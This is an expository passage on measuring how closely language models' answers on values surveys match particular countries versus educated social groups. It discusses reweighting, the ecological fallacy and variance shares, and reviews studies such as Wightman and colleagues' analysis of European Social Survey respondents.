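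The education gap is another way to test these hypotheses. Under the shared-graduate hypothesis, the gap must be largest in the countries farthest from the model, because graduates there agree with graduates elsewhere but non-graduates do not. Under the additive hypothesis, the gap is about the same in every country. If the gap were small everywhere, education could explain little of the difference between countries, even if their proportions of graduates differed widely.

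An ordinary national survey is large enough to detect differences of this size. A random sample of 1,200 people from C would include about 120 graduates. If their answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on their mean would be a little under half a point. That is small enough to distinguish a distance of 0 from 3.6 easily, and usually 3.6 from 4.5. The differences in real data may be smaller, and the truth may lie between the hypotheses. For example, graduates might agree closely across Europe but not beyond it, or on abortion but not on taxes. Mixed patterns like these would be visible in the distances to graduates but not in the country means.

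### What reweighting can and cannot test

A common way to allow for education is to reweight respondents so that every country has the same share of graduates. Suppose a researcher reweights A, B and C to 25 percent graduates. In A, where 40 percent have degrees, each graduate now counts as 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25. In C, each graduate counts as 2.5 people and each non-graduate as about 0.83. The new country means are as follows.

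| Population | A | B | C | Spread between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting (all three) | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Shared-graduate | 7.25 | 5.75 | 4.25 | 3.0 |
| National | 7.4 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Additive | 7.25 | 5.85 | 3.65 | 3.6 |

The reduction in the spread is the composition effect, the part of the difference between countries that arises because one has more graduates than another. It is 0.9 points in the shared-graduate population, 0.3 in the additive one and zero in the national one.

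More than three quarters of the spread remains in the shared-graduate population, even though the model there matches graduates perfectly and has no national bias of its own. Reweighting equalises the share of graduates, which makes p in the distance formula the same everywhere. It does not change what non-graduates think, so the education gap stays the same in each country. Non-graduates average 7 in A and 3 in C and make up 75 percent of each reweighted sample, which leaves a spread of 0.75 × 4 = 3.0.

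A large remaining spread therefore does not refute the shared-graduate hypothesis. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted European countries to a common social mix, the spread of the country averages fell by only 1 to 15 percent, depending on the model. This supports their conclusion that differences in social composition do not explain the differences between countries, but it does not show that graduates in different countries are unequally close to the models.

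How much reweighting narrows the spread also depends on the target mix, which the researcher chooses. In the shared-graduate population, if every country has a share t of graduates, the spread is:

spread = (1 − t) × 4

With no graduates, the spread is 4.0, slightly more than before reweighting. It falls to 2.0 with 50 percent graduates and to zero with 100 percent. In the other two populations, the spread stays at 3.9 or 3.6 whatever the target. Researchers could reweight the same data to several targets and check whether the countries converge as the share of graduates rises. A target of 100 percent is equivalent to dropping the non-graduates, which is simpler and needs no weights.

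A small remaining spread would be more informative. If countries differed little after reweighting to 25 percent graduates, their non-graduates would also have to be similar, unless differences among graduates happened to cancel differences among non-graduates. Most of the original spread would then have been a composition effect, which would seriously weaken the national hypothesis.

### A model more extreme than every country

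The example puts the model at 8, an answer that some people in at least one country could plausibly give. Real models sometimes give answers beyond every country's average. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models always answered 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale where 10 means "always justifiable".

No country in a recent comparison reaches that level. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) gives the share of people who answered 8, 9 or 10 to this question in 23 countries. Sweden is highest, at 81 percent, followed by Norway at 76 and Germany at 67. The United States is at 44 percent, Russia at 7 and Nigeria at 2. Even if all those Swedes had answered 10 and the remaining 19 percent had answered 7, Sweden's mean would be 9.4, and the true figure is probably lower.

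Some country must still be the nearest. For any model that answers 10, the distance to each country is 10 minus the country's mean, so ranking countries by closeness to the model is the same as ranking them from most to least permissive. A hypothetical answer of 50 would produce the same ranking. A model could answer 10 because its training text came mostly from liberal Swedes, because its developers trained it not to condemn gay people, or because it tends to pick the end of a scale. The model would be closest to Sweden in all three cases, so that result does not help to choose between these explanations.

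The same thing happens within a country. In the British data, 74 percent of non-religious people answered 8 or above, compared with 55 percent of religious people and 50 percent of people aged 65 and over. A model that answers 10 will probably be nearer to secular Britons than to religious ones, and nearer to Britons under 65 than to older ones. Here too, the difference only reflects which people are more permissive, so it isn't a finding about whom the model resembles.

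Comparing the model with graduates in each country does not solve the problem. Suppose the model in the invented example answered 10 instead of 8. In the shared-graduate population, its distance to graduates would be 2 points in A, B and C. These equal distances would correctly show that the three countries' graduates agree with one another, but they would reveal little about the model, because any answer above 8 would have given equal distances. A researcher can still usefully report that the model is more permissive than the average of every group in the comparison, without naming a nearest country.

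An old survey can make a model look more extreme than it is. In Britain, the share who considered homosexuality justifiable doubled from 33 percent in 2009 to 66 percent in 2022. The Swedish, German and American figures are from 2017 or 2018. If opinion in those countries has kept moving in the same direction, a model trained on recent writing could be noticeably more accepting than their published averages and still match the views of many current residents.

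Combining several questions into one position can hide answers outside the range of country averages. GPT-4o is only 0.20 units from Finland on Tao and colleagues' map, but its answer on homosexuality in Nguyen and Ahmad's study was more extreme than any country's average. For some other models, even the combined position is extreme. Two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored 3.8 and 4.0 on the secular axis, too high for Nguyen and Ahmad's plot of 88 countries, which stops at 2.6.

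When the questions are about money, the country nearest to a model can be very different. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) put 14 questions about risk, losses and delayed payments to seven models, including GPT-4o, and compared the median answers with those of participants in 53 countries. On seven of the eight questions about risk, the models' typical answer equalled the highest value for any country or model in the data. Tanzania was the only country in the same cluster as the models. Erdem and Ashok suggested that the similarity might arise because companies use East African workers to rate model outputs.

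The models' high answers may have a simpler explanation. Erdem and Ashok also found that the models tended to value a gamble at its expected value, the average amount it would pay if played many times. A model that does this would give high answers regardless of who had rated its outputs, and would be nearest to whichever country also answered high. So the same GPT-4o is nearest to Finland on one set of questions and to Tanzania on another, and neither result shows that Finns or Tanzanians shaped it.

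### The ecological fallacy and confounding

Country means support some conclusions about people. A's mean is 7.4 and C's is 3.5, so people in A give higher answers on average than people in C. This follows from the means because everyone in a national sample counts as having the same nationality, and it is true in all three populations.

The graduate shares and country means do not establish that a graduate from A gives a higher answer than a graduate from C, or that graduates in A give higher answers than non-graduates in A. Both claims depend on how education and answers are related within each country, and the three populations show that the same shares and means allow opposite conclusions. In the strict sense, the ecological fallacy is inferring a claim about individuals from aggregate figures like these, as anyone does who infers the national hypothesis from country means.

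Confounding is a different problem, and it can occur without averaging. It arises when a trait that affects the outcome also differs between the groups, which distorts the comparison. Suppose a researcher has the individual answers of thousands of people from A and C, but nobody asked about their schooling. Comparing A and C still mixes the effect of nationality with the effect of having more graduates. The remedy is to record schooling and compare people with the same amount of it.

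The ecological problem can also occur without confounding by education. Suppose countries A, B and C each had 25 percent graduates, with mean answers of 7.25, 5.75 and 4.25. Education could not confound a comparison between them, because the share of graduates is the same in each. Yet the same means could arise if graduates answered 8 everywhere and the others answered 7, 5 and 3, or if education made no difference within any country. Adjusting for the share of graduates would not distinguish these cases, and neither would adding a hundred more countries with the same share.

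Most country scores have both problems. Reweighting individual answers corrects for confounding by education, but to find out whether nationality matters equally for graduates and non-graduates, researchers must compare each group separately across countries.

Even that comparison can leave other confounders, since graduates may also differ from their compatriots in age, income or religion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares ways of scoring models against national answers. It acknowledges that age and economic status may matter alongside nationality, so it does not claim that models represent some countries better than others, which it says would need a more detailed method.

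## Do graduates in different countries hold the same views?

Under the shared-graduate hypothesis, graduates in Cairo, Seoul and Stockholm should hold much the same views. Surveys can test this without a language model. If it is false, no model can match graduates everywhere, because graduates share no single set of views.

### Variation within and between countries

If nationality almost fully determined people's answers, education would have little left to explain. To measure how much nationality accounts for, researchers split the variance of the answers to a question into two parts. One part, B, is the variance of the country means. The other, W, is the variance of people's answers around their own country's mean. The between-country share is:

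share = B / (B + W)

It is 0 if every country has the same mean, and 1 if countries differ but everybody gives the same answer as their compatriots.

*Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) calculated this share for questions in the seventh wave of the WVS, using the answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries. It averaged 31 percent for questions about sexuality and 26 percent for religion, but only 13 percent for the economy and 9 percent for science and technology. In every domain, answers varied more within countries than between them. The subjects with the largest national differences are also prominent on the cultural map, where homosexuality, abortion and the importance of God are three of the ten items. A score based on questions about science would measure much smaller national differences.

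Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, studied which values people consider most important. They used data on students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and WVS samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high priority to values associated with autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others), and only conformity values seemed to be shared within some societies but not others. This gives no special support to the shared-graduate hypothesis, because the agreement includes non-graduates. A model whose answers gave high priority to autonomy would be close to most people in most countries.

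Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework of four cultural dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which Hofstede called masculinity) and discomfort with uncertainty. Country accounted for between 16 and 21 percent of the variance, depending on the dimension. Some other groupings accounted for as much or more. Seven broad occupational categories, for example, accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power. Education level accounted for somewhat less variance than country on that dimension and on discomfort with uncertainty, but it had far fewer categories than the 32 countries and regions in the data.

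Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be more like a Shanghai lawyer's than like those of a construction worker a few blocks away. This is very close to the shared-graduate hypothesis, but they did not compare lawyers in the two cities. The shares above come from tests of one trait at a time, so the education groups mix samples from many countries. If the samples with the most schooling came mainly from rich countries, part of the difference between education levels would be a difference between countries. A second analysis tested several traits together, and country was a statistically significant predictor on only two of the four dimensions. But that analysis also included national wealth, which could account for variation that would otherwise be attributed to country. The respondents averaged 14.1 years of schooling, so the data probably include few of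 the less educated people whose views, under the shared-graduate hypothesis, differ most from country to country.

### How small shares produce distinct national averages

A between-country share of 10 or 20 percent means that the answers of people in different countries overlap a great deal. The countries' averages can still be clearly distinct, because averaging cancels most of the variation among individuals. For averages of n randomly chosen compatriots, the within-country variance falls to W/n, and the between-country share becomes:

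share among averages = B / (B + W/n)

The table applies this formula to groups of 25, roughly the number of WVS respondents per town or village. It also gives the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring of two countries answers higher than a random person from the other, assuming bell-shaped distributions and a typical difference between their means. The last row uses Hofstede's own figure for his survey, in which country accounted for 4.2 percent of the variance in answers, as Taras and colleagues report.

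| Questions about | Between-country share among individuals | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country answers higher | Between-country share among averages of 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| Religion | 26% | 72% | 90% |
| The economy | 13% | 65% | 79% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 62% | 71% |
| Work values (Hofstede) | 4.2% | 58% | 52% |

When two people from different countries are compared on science and technology, the one from the higher-scoring country gives the higher answer only 62 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Yet 71 percent of the variance among the group averages lies between countries.

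Combining questions has a similar effect. Suppose that 10 percent of the variance in each question lies between countries, and a researcher has to guess which of two typical countries a person comes from. With a single answer, the researcher would be right about 59 percent of the time. With answers to 26 questions, the figure would be about 89 percent if the answers were unrelated within each country. Real answers are related, so the gain is smaller, but many weak national differences can still add up to a clear one. A person's country can therefore be a poor predictor of what they think, even though countries have distinct profiles.

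The same arithmetic applies to education. If graduates differed slightly from other people on each question, the averages of large groups of graduates would separate just as clearly from those of non-graduates. Averaging reveals whatever distinguishes the groups the researcher chose, so it emphasises national differences only when those groups are nations or places within them.

### Regions and towns as evidence for national culture

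In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) defended the nation as a cultural unit. They used cluster analysis to group 299 regions in 28 countries by the similarity of their WVS answers. Regions mostly grouped with others from their own country, whereas they should have mixed freely across borders if national culture were unimportant. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial borders often cut across ethnic and linguistic areas, 58 of 64 regions grouped with others from their own country. However, Minkov and Hofstede chose their 26 questions by trial and error, which may have favoured questions that produce tidy national clusters.

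Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, points out a further weakness of using regions as units. If two ethnic groups live in the same proportions in two regions, both regions will have the national average, however much the groups differ. Van Pinxteren therefore divided people by ethnic and language group, using the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries with a different set of questions. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67 percent) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91 percent of the African regions in the earlier study. Nationality still mattered for most groups, but less than the regional averages had suggested.

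Regional averages hide education gaps in the same way. Every region contains both graduates and non-graduates, and if the proportions are similar across a country, its regions will have similar averages however far apart the two groups are. The clustering of regions by nation is therefore weak evidence about graduates. Van Pinxteren's approach would give a better test if researchers treated each country's graduates and non-graduates as separate groups. Graduates should cluster with graduates from other countries if they share the same views, or with their non-graduate compatriots if nationality matters more.

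Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, summarises a paper written with Akaliyski, Bond and Minkov that compares a nation to a gravitational field. Using the WVS, they found that nations account for most of the variation in values after individual answers are averaged by town or region. They call this the "miracle of aggregation", but the table above shows that averages of any random groups of compatriots would behave similarly. They also found that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and various socio-demographic categories, explain negligible variance beyond what nations already capture, which is harder to reconcile with the shared-graduate hypothesis.

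In the invented shared-graduate population of countries A, B and C, the variance of the country means is 2.58, and differences between graduates and non-graduates within countries add an average of 1.46. If education adds almost nothing in real data, the typical education gap must be much smaller than in this example. But explained variance can understate how distinctive a small group is. If 5 percent of a country's people are graduates and they differ from everyone else by one standard deviation, education explains less than 5 percent of the variance there.

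Taras and colleagues' figures are also for averages, since each data point is the mean of a whole sample. If these had been random samples of each country's people, most of the variance should have been between countries, but about 80 percent was within them. The samples came from particular groups, such as students, clerks and managers, and different researchers collected them over several decades. Some of the variation within countries must therefore come from differences in method and period, and some probably comes from real differences between social groups. A town's average combines people from many occupations, so it evens out group differences that remain in these samples.

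### Students and the general public

A more direct test compares people in similar social positions across countries. Hofstede partly did this by surveying only employees in information technology. Country accounted for little of the variation in their answers, but enough to give the countries distinct averages.

*Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* (Hanel and Vione, 2016) compared students with the general public in 59 countries on 12 measures of personality and attitudes. Students varied as much as the general public did, both between and within countries. This contradicts what researchers often assume, that students are more alike across countries than general populations are. If higher education produced a common outlook, the student averages should have been closer together than those of the general public.

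The differences between students and the public were sometimes substantial but followed no consistent pattern. Two common measures of national culture, embeddedness (an emphasis on tradition and the group) and intellectual autonomy (an emphasis on pursuing one's own ideas), did not explain them. This inconsistency is also a problem for the additive hypothesis, which requires education to shift people by about the same amount everywhere.

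These results weaken the shared-graduate hypothesis but do not refute it. Students are younger than most graduates and have not finished the education whose effect is in question. If the student samples in some countries were small, chance would have pushed their averages apart and made the gaps look more erratic. The measures also included the five main personality traits, which alignment scores do not use. Graduates in different countries could differ in personality and on many attitudes yet agree about homosexuality or religion.

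Some research on language models has nevertheless assumed that educated people are alike everywhere. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* describes a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, not the team that tested DeepSeek-R1. The study compared two American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, with two Chinese ones, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, and found that the American models expressed individualist values and the Chinese models collectivist ones. Its only human benchmark was 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers treated as a proxy for Western people on the assumption that young, educated people have more individualist values.

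A study of national bias needs to separate two hypotheses: that a model answers like people from a particular country, and that it answers like educated people. Assuming that educated young Chinese people answer like Westerners confuses the two. If the assumption is true, a model that resembles them could equally be described as Western, educated or Chinese. If it is false, the study had no Western benchmark.

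*Made-in China, Thinking in America* used much larger samples from both countries, and one of its results shows that national labels can be unreliable for individuals. On a 36-item moral questionnaire, the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to those of individual Chinese participants. On 19 WVS questions about what is justifiable, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect.

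The first result could arise because the Chinese participants disagreed more among themselves or answered less consistently, rather than because Chinese people hold American values. Either would make them less similar to any fixed set of answers, including their own average, and could make a model look American for the same reason. This is unlikely to fully explain the models' results, because the difference in similarity between the two nationalities was substantially greater for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average.

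### Education gaps of different sizes

Education might move opinion by different amounts, or in different directions, depending on a country's wealth and political freedom. Suppose non-graduates average 6 on a ten-point scale of acceptance of homosexuality in a rich, free country, and 3 in a poorer, less free one. The table shows four possible patterns among graduates.

| Education gap | Graduates in the freer country | Graduates in the less free country | Difference between the graduates |
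|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both (1 and 1) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Larger in the less free country (1 and 4) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Larger in the freer country (2 and 0.5) | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Opposite directions (1 and −1) | 7 | 2 | 5 |

If the gap between graduates and non-graduates is the same in both countries, as the additive hypothesis assumes, graduates differ across countries as much as non-graduates do. A larger gap in the less free country brings the two countries' graduates closer together, but they agree fully only if the extra gap equals the whole difference between the countries' non-graduates. If that difference is 4 points and the extra gap is 2.5, the graduates are still 1.5 points apart.

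If the gap between graduates and non-graduates were larger in the freer country, graduates in the two countries would differ more than non-graduates do, which would contradict the shared-graduate hypothesis. A model that answered 8 would match only the freer country's graduates, so it would have both a real country bias and a real class bias. If the gaps ran in opposite directions, more schooling would move people in the less free country away from the model's answer.

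Graduates in poorer countries may have studied abroad or read the same books as graduates in richer ones, which would make their views more similar. In a country whose government controls what universities teach, more schooling might expose people to more official doctrine and do little to make them more tolerant. The effect of education could also depend on the topic. A degree might make people in one country less religious without making them more supportive of democracy or of equal roles for men and women.

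In Sweden, 81 percent of people chose 8 or above on the homosexuality question, so the top of the scale prevents graduates from scoring much higher than everyone else. The education gap could therefore be smaller in Sweden than in a less permissive country even if Swedish universities had just as much influence. Researchers need to compare the graduates' averages as well as the gaps.

A finding that education makes people more tolerant on average worldwide would not show whether graduates in different countries hold the same views, since it is compatible with the first three patterns in the table. Hanel and Vione found that students vary as much between countries as the public does, which fits the first pattern better than the second. But the gaps they found between students and the public were inconsistent, which suggests that no single pattern holds for every attitude and country.

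### City residents

Graduates often live in cities, so a model's bias toward city residents could look like a bias toward the educated. Taras and colleagues grouped countries by the percentage of their people who live in cities, and this was one of the few characteristics that grouped values no better than country did. But that percentage describes a whole country, so it cannot show whether people in Lagos and Paris think alike.

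The finding about towns that Welzel summarises is more informative. If city residents worldwide shared an outlook, the averages for large cities should resemble one another more than they resemble the averages for other places in the same country. Instead, differences between nations accounted for most of the variation among towns and regions, which counts against a strong worldwide urban culture. But the averages combine graduates and non-graduates, so they cannot show whether education matters more in cities. Testing that would require at least four groups in each country: urban graduates, urban non-graduates, graduates elsewhere, and non-graduates elsewhere.

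### Preferences among chatbot answers

People may differ less by country in what they want from a chatbot than in how they answer a values survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, as part of the work behind Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's preferences among model answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each national sample representative by age, gender, education and region.

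Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for story ideas or a wedding toast, and chose the best of four replies. For 70 percent of the requests, three replies represented the two ends and the middle of one axis of the cultural map. The fourth was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers scored a choice as 1 for a secular or self-expression reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. They then averaged each person's scores on each axis, leaving out choices of the default reply.

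In all five countries, the scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely around it. The distributions were very similar across countries, so the axes that separate nations in the WVS did not separate them here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the WVS covers subjects such as God and abortion.

Some of the spread would have appeared even if participants had ignored values. On average, 14 of a person's 20 requests concerned the two axes, or seven per axis if they were evenly divided. If people chose at random from the three scored replies to each of seven requests, about a quarter of them would average below 0.3 or above 0.7, and every country would have the same distribution, centred on the middle of the scale. The similarity between countries may therefore partly reflect choices people made for reasons other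 than values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression sides of the two axes, and they matched only 41 percent of the participants' scores. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

Because the five populations had such similar preferences, a model with this bias would be close to many people in each country and far from many others, and ranking the countries would reveal little. The people it matches could be mostly graduates, or they could share some other trait. Dividing the participants in each country by education would help show which.

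## Splitting the score by country and social group

Most studies that try to separate nationality from education still give each country a single score, then test whether the country's wealth or schooling predicts that score. A few studies divide people into social groups. Only Wightman and colleagues have scored individuals in many countries and compared them by both nationality and social position, and their data are almost entirely European.

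### The wealth and schooling of whole countries

*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tests which part of WEIRD best predicts how close a country's answers are to a model's. The researchers put 47 WVS questions on social values to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of each of 64 countries and territories. They also scored each country on whether it is Western, and on its average years of schooling, industrial performance, income per head and political rights. A regression on all five components estimated how the distance changes with each one while the others stay constant.

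*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* used almost the same measures with five models, including GPT-3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen, but examined each component separately. It ranked countries by the component and by closeness to the model, then compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the rankings put every pair of countries in the same order, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

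| Component | Qi and colleagues: change in distance (p-value) | *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*: rank correlation with closeness, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Western | −0.32 (.047) | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| Educated | −0.12 (.355) | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Industrialized | 0.01 (.908) | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Rich | −0.47 (.004) | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Democratic | −0.13 (.185) | 0.30 to 0.42 |

A negative number in the middle column means that countries with more of the component are closer to the model. Qi and colleagues concluded that wealth is the strongest predictor, ahead of being Western, and found no significant separate effect of schooling. In the other study, schooling predicts closeness better than wealth does for all five models, and democracy predicts it best.

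The two studies used different questions and distance measures, but their disagreement also shows how hard it is to separate the components. Rich countries tend to have more schooling and more political rights, so few of the 64 countries in the regression can help separate the effects of wealth, schooling and rights. The estimate for schooling is −0.12, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.25 on either side. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the estimate for being Western.

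Even the order of the top two predictors depends on the choice of units. Qi and colleagues coded Western countries as 1 and others as −1, so the difference between a Western and a non-Western country is twice the coefficient of 0.32, or 0.64. The wealth coefficient of 0.47 is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in income.

More countries and better measures would make these estimates more precise, but the estimates would still be ecological. If the shared-graduate hypothesis is true and non-graduates in rich countries think more like graduates, national income could predict the distance better than schooling does, even though the model matches only graduates. A large coefficient for schooling would be just as ambiguous, as the invented countries A, B and C show.

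Qi and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. A rating of each country's internet freedom statistically accounted for part of the effects of wealth and of being Western, while the percentage of people online did not. Censorship could plausibly limit what a country's people contribute to training text. But this analysis also compares countries, so it does not show which people in the freer countries wrote the text.

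### Social groups in the United States

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) published the first large study of how close language models' answers are to those of social groups, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans with the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as education, income, religion and political ideology. They based their score on the Wasserstein distance, and Liu and colleagues later used the same formula for countries.

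Whether a model was closer to richer or poorer Americans depended on how developers had trained it. OpenAI's davinci, a base model trained only to predict text, scored 0.801 with Americans who had incomes under $30,000 and 0.777 with those who had incomes of $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. Similarly, base models were closest to people with less education, and OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to the well educated.

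Saying that a model is "closest to" a group can be a weak claim. text-davinci-003 was closer to the richest group than to the poorest, but it was farther from the richest group than davinci was. Its score also varied much more by ideology than by income, at 0.661 for very conservative Americans and 0.721 for liberals.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to the feedback-trained models resembled the workers OpenAI had described hiring to rate answers, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. If these workers shaped the models, then educated people from more than one part of the world did so, which would fit the shared-graduate hypothesis. But Santurkar and colleagues warned against concluding that the workers had this influence, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

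The study showed that a model can favour some social groups over others within one country, which contradicts the strict national hypothesis. It could not show whether a graduate in Egypt is as close to the model as a graduate in Ohio, since everyone in the polls lived in the United States. The models it tested are also long out of date, and later models may not have the same class bias, given the difference between davinci and text-davinci-003.

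### Individual scores in 30 countries

Wightman and colleagues combined the two kinds of comparison. They used all 50,116 respondents from the eleventh round of the ESS and kept each person's country alongside 15 social variables, including education, income, occupation, religion, gender, generation and type of home area.

The researchers tested ten model versions from four companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5; two models from China's DeepSeek; and Mistral Large and two settings of Mistral Medium 3.5 from France's Mistral. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, without being told to imagine a particular person, and the researchers used its most common answer. They selected 47 questions on values and opinions. Because the ESS asks some of these in several wordings, there were 53 items, and the researchers kept the 45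 that every model answered.

Each respondent then received a separate score for each model:

person's score = average over questions of [1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options]

Average scores ranged from 0.581 (GPT-5.5 and one setting of Mistral Medium) to 0.745 (Claude Opus 4.7). To compare groups, Wightman and colleagues subtracted each model's overall average from the group's average for that model, then averaged these differences over the ten models. A group at +0.01 is slightly closer to the models than respondents in general are.

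The researchers scored each person before averaging, so they could group the same scores by country, education or both. A group's score measures the model's average distance to the people in it rather than its distance to an average person. A drawback is that people who give extreme answers will tend to score lower with a model that often answers near the middle of the scale, whatever their values are.

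To check for this, Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Social groups differed in how extreme their answers were, but not in a way that could explain the main pattern. The problem was most serious for Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models, which often gave middling answers.

### Which Europeans are closest to the models

The scores rise with social position. People with more education, higher incomes or white-collar jobs are closer to the models, as are people whose families had no money troubles when they were children. Scores are noticeably higher for people with doctorates than for those with master's degrees. Unemployed people tend to be farther from the models. The class bias that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-trained models therefore also appears in models released three or more years later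 by companies in three countries.

The differences are easier to judge next to the variation among individuals. Country alone accounts for 27.8 percent of the variation in people's scores with Claude Opus 4.6, and the standard deviation of the country averages for that model is 0.0315. These figures imply a standard deviation among individuals of about 0.0315 / √0.278 = 0.06, and the figures for Mistral Large give almost the same result. If the distributions are bell-shaped, this value lets us estimate how often a random member of the closer group is closer to a typical model than a random member of the other group.

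| Groups compared | Difference in average score | Chance that the person from the closer group is closer |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 85% |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 73% |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 68% |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 54% |

Sweden is the closest country and Bulgaria the farthest, and they differ by more than the groups within any one social variable. On a question with eleven options, a difference of 0.0896 corresponds to about one point on the scale. The comparison slightly exaggerates the importance of country, because the extremes of 30 groups will usually be farther apart than the extremes of five or six. Each person also has many social traits at once, so a rich Protestant with a doctorate could differ from a poor Muslim who left school early by more than the gap in any single row of the table.

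Among the residence types, people on farms or in the countryside score highest, at +0.0145, about a quarter of a standard deviation. People in the suburbs of big cities are closer to the models than people in the cities themselves. Wightman and colleagues found no overall trend from urban to rural, so the European data support the objection that models match an educated urban class on education but not on urban residence.

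The pattern for internet use is equally hard to explain if models simply match the people who wrote their training text. The groups that spend the most time online score high, as this theory predicts, but so do those that spend the least.

These group averages pool people from 30 countries, so they may partly reflect where each group's members live. Protestants are common in the Nordic countries, which score high, and Orthodox Christians are common in Bulgaria and Serbia. The high score for people who say they live in the countryside could similarly come from the countries where many people give that answer. Country can therefore confound the group averages, just as education can confound the country scores.

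Averaging across models can also create patterns that do not describe the individual models. Whether young or old people are closer to a model depends mainly on the model, but averaging the models together produces a U-shape, with the youngest and oldest generations farther from the models than people in between.

### Whether social composition explains the country differences

If Sweden scored higher than Bulgaria only because it has more graduates, more prosperous people and fewer religious people, the difference would disappear once the two countries had the same social mix. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents.

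They first trained a statistical model to predict a person's country from the 15 social variables. It was right 35 percent of the time, far better than a blind guess among 30 countries, so the countries differ considerably socially. They then weighted each respondent by the inverse of the predicted probability that someone with those traits lives in the respondent's country. A Bulgarian with a doctorate, for example, would count for more if doctorates were rarer in Bulgaria than in the whole sample. After reweighting, every country has roughly the social mix of the 30 countries combined.

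The table shows the standard deviation of the country averages before and after this step for four of the models.

| Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0241 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 | 1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0168 | 0.0143 | 15% |

The reduction was too small to distinguish from zero for six of the ten model versions. The broad order of the countries stayed the same when the researchers changed how they treated people whose traits were very unusual for their country.

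Reweighting did not fully match the countries. Religion, the social variable with the largest differences in score, remained noticeably unbalanced. About 21 percent of respondents had not given their income, and 12 percent had no recorded occupation. A complete adjustment might therefore reduce the spread somewhat more. But it would have to be many times as effective to make the countries similar, which seems unlikely given how little adjusting for the other variables reduced the spread.

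This is strong evidence against a pure composition effect, though not against the shared-graduate hypothesis, which is compatible with a large spread after reweighting.

The analysis also does not establish that nationality itself is the cause. "Country" here stands for everything that differs between national samples apart from the 15 variables, including politics, history, news media and how a translator worded a question. Wightman and colleagues cite research that supports comparing ESS answers across countries, so translation is unlikely to explain differences this large, though it may contribute to them.

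### How much country explains, and on which questions

A country average can be distinctive even if nationality predicts individuals' scores poorly. Wightman and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in individual scores they could predict from country, the 15 social variables, or both. They trained each statistical model on nine tenths of the respondents and tested it on the remaining tenth, so that it could not do well by memorising respondents.

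Country alone predicts 7.3 percent of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other models. This is about as much as all 15 social variables predict together, or more.

Country and the social variables together explain substantially more of the variation in closeness than either does alone, from 27.8 percent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. This counts against the view that closeness depends only on nationality or only on social traits, since adding either to the other improves the prediction. More than half of the variation remains unexplained for every model, because people of the same nationality, class and religion often disagree.

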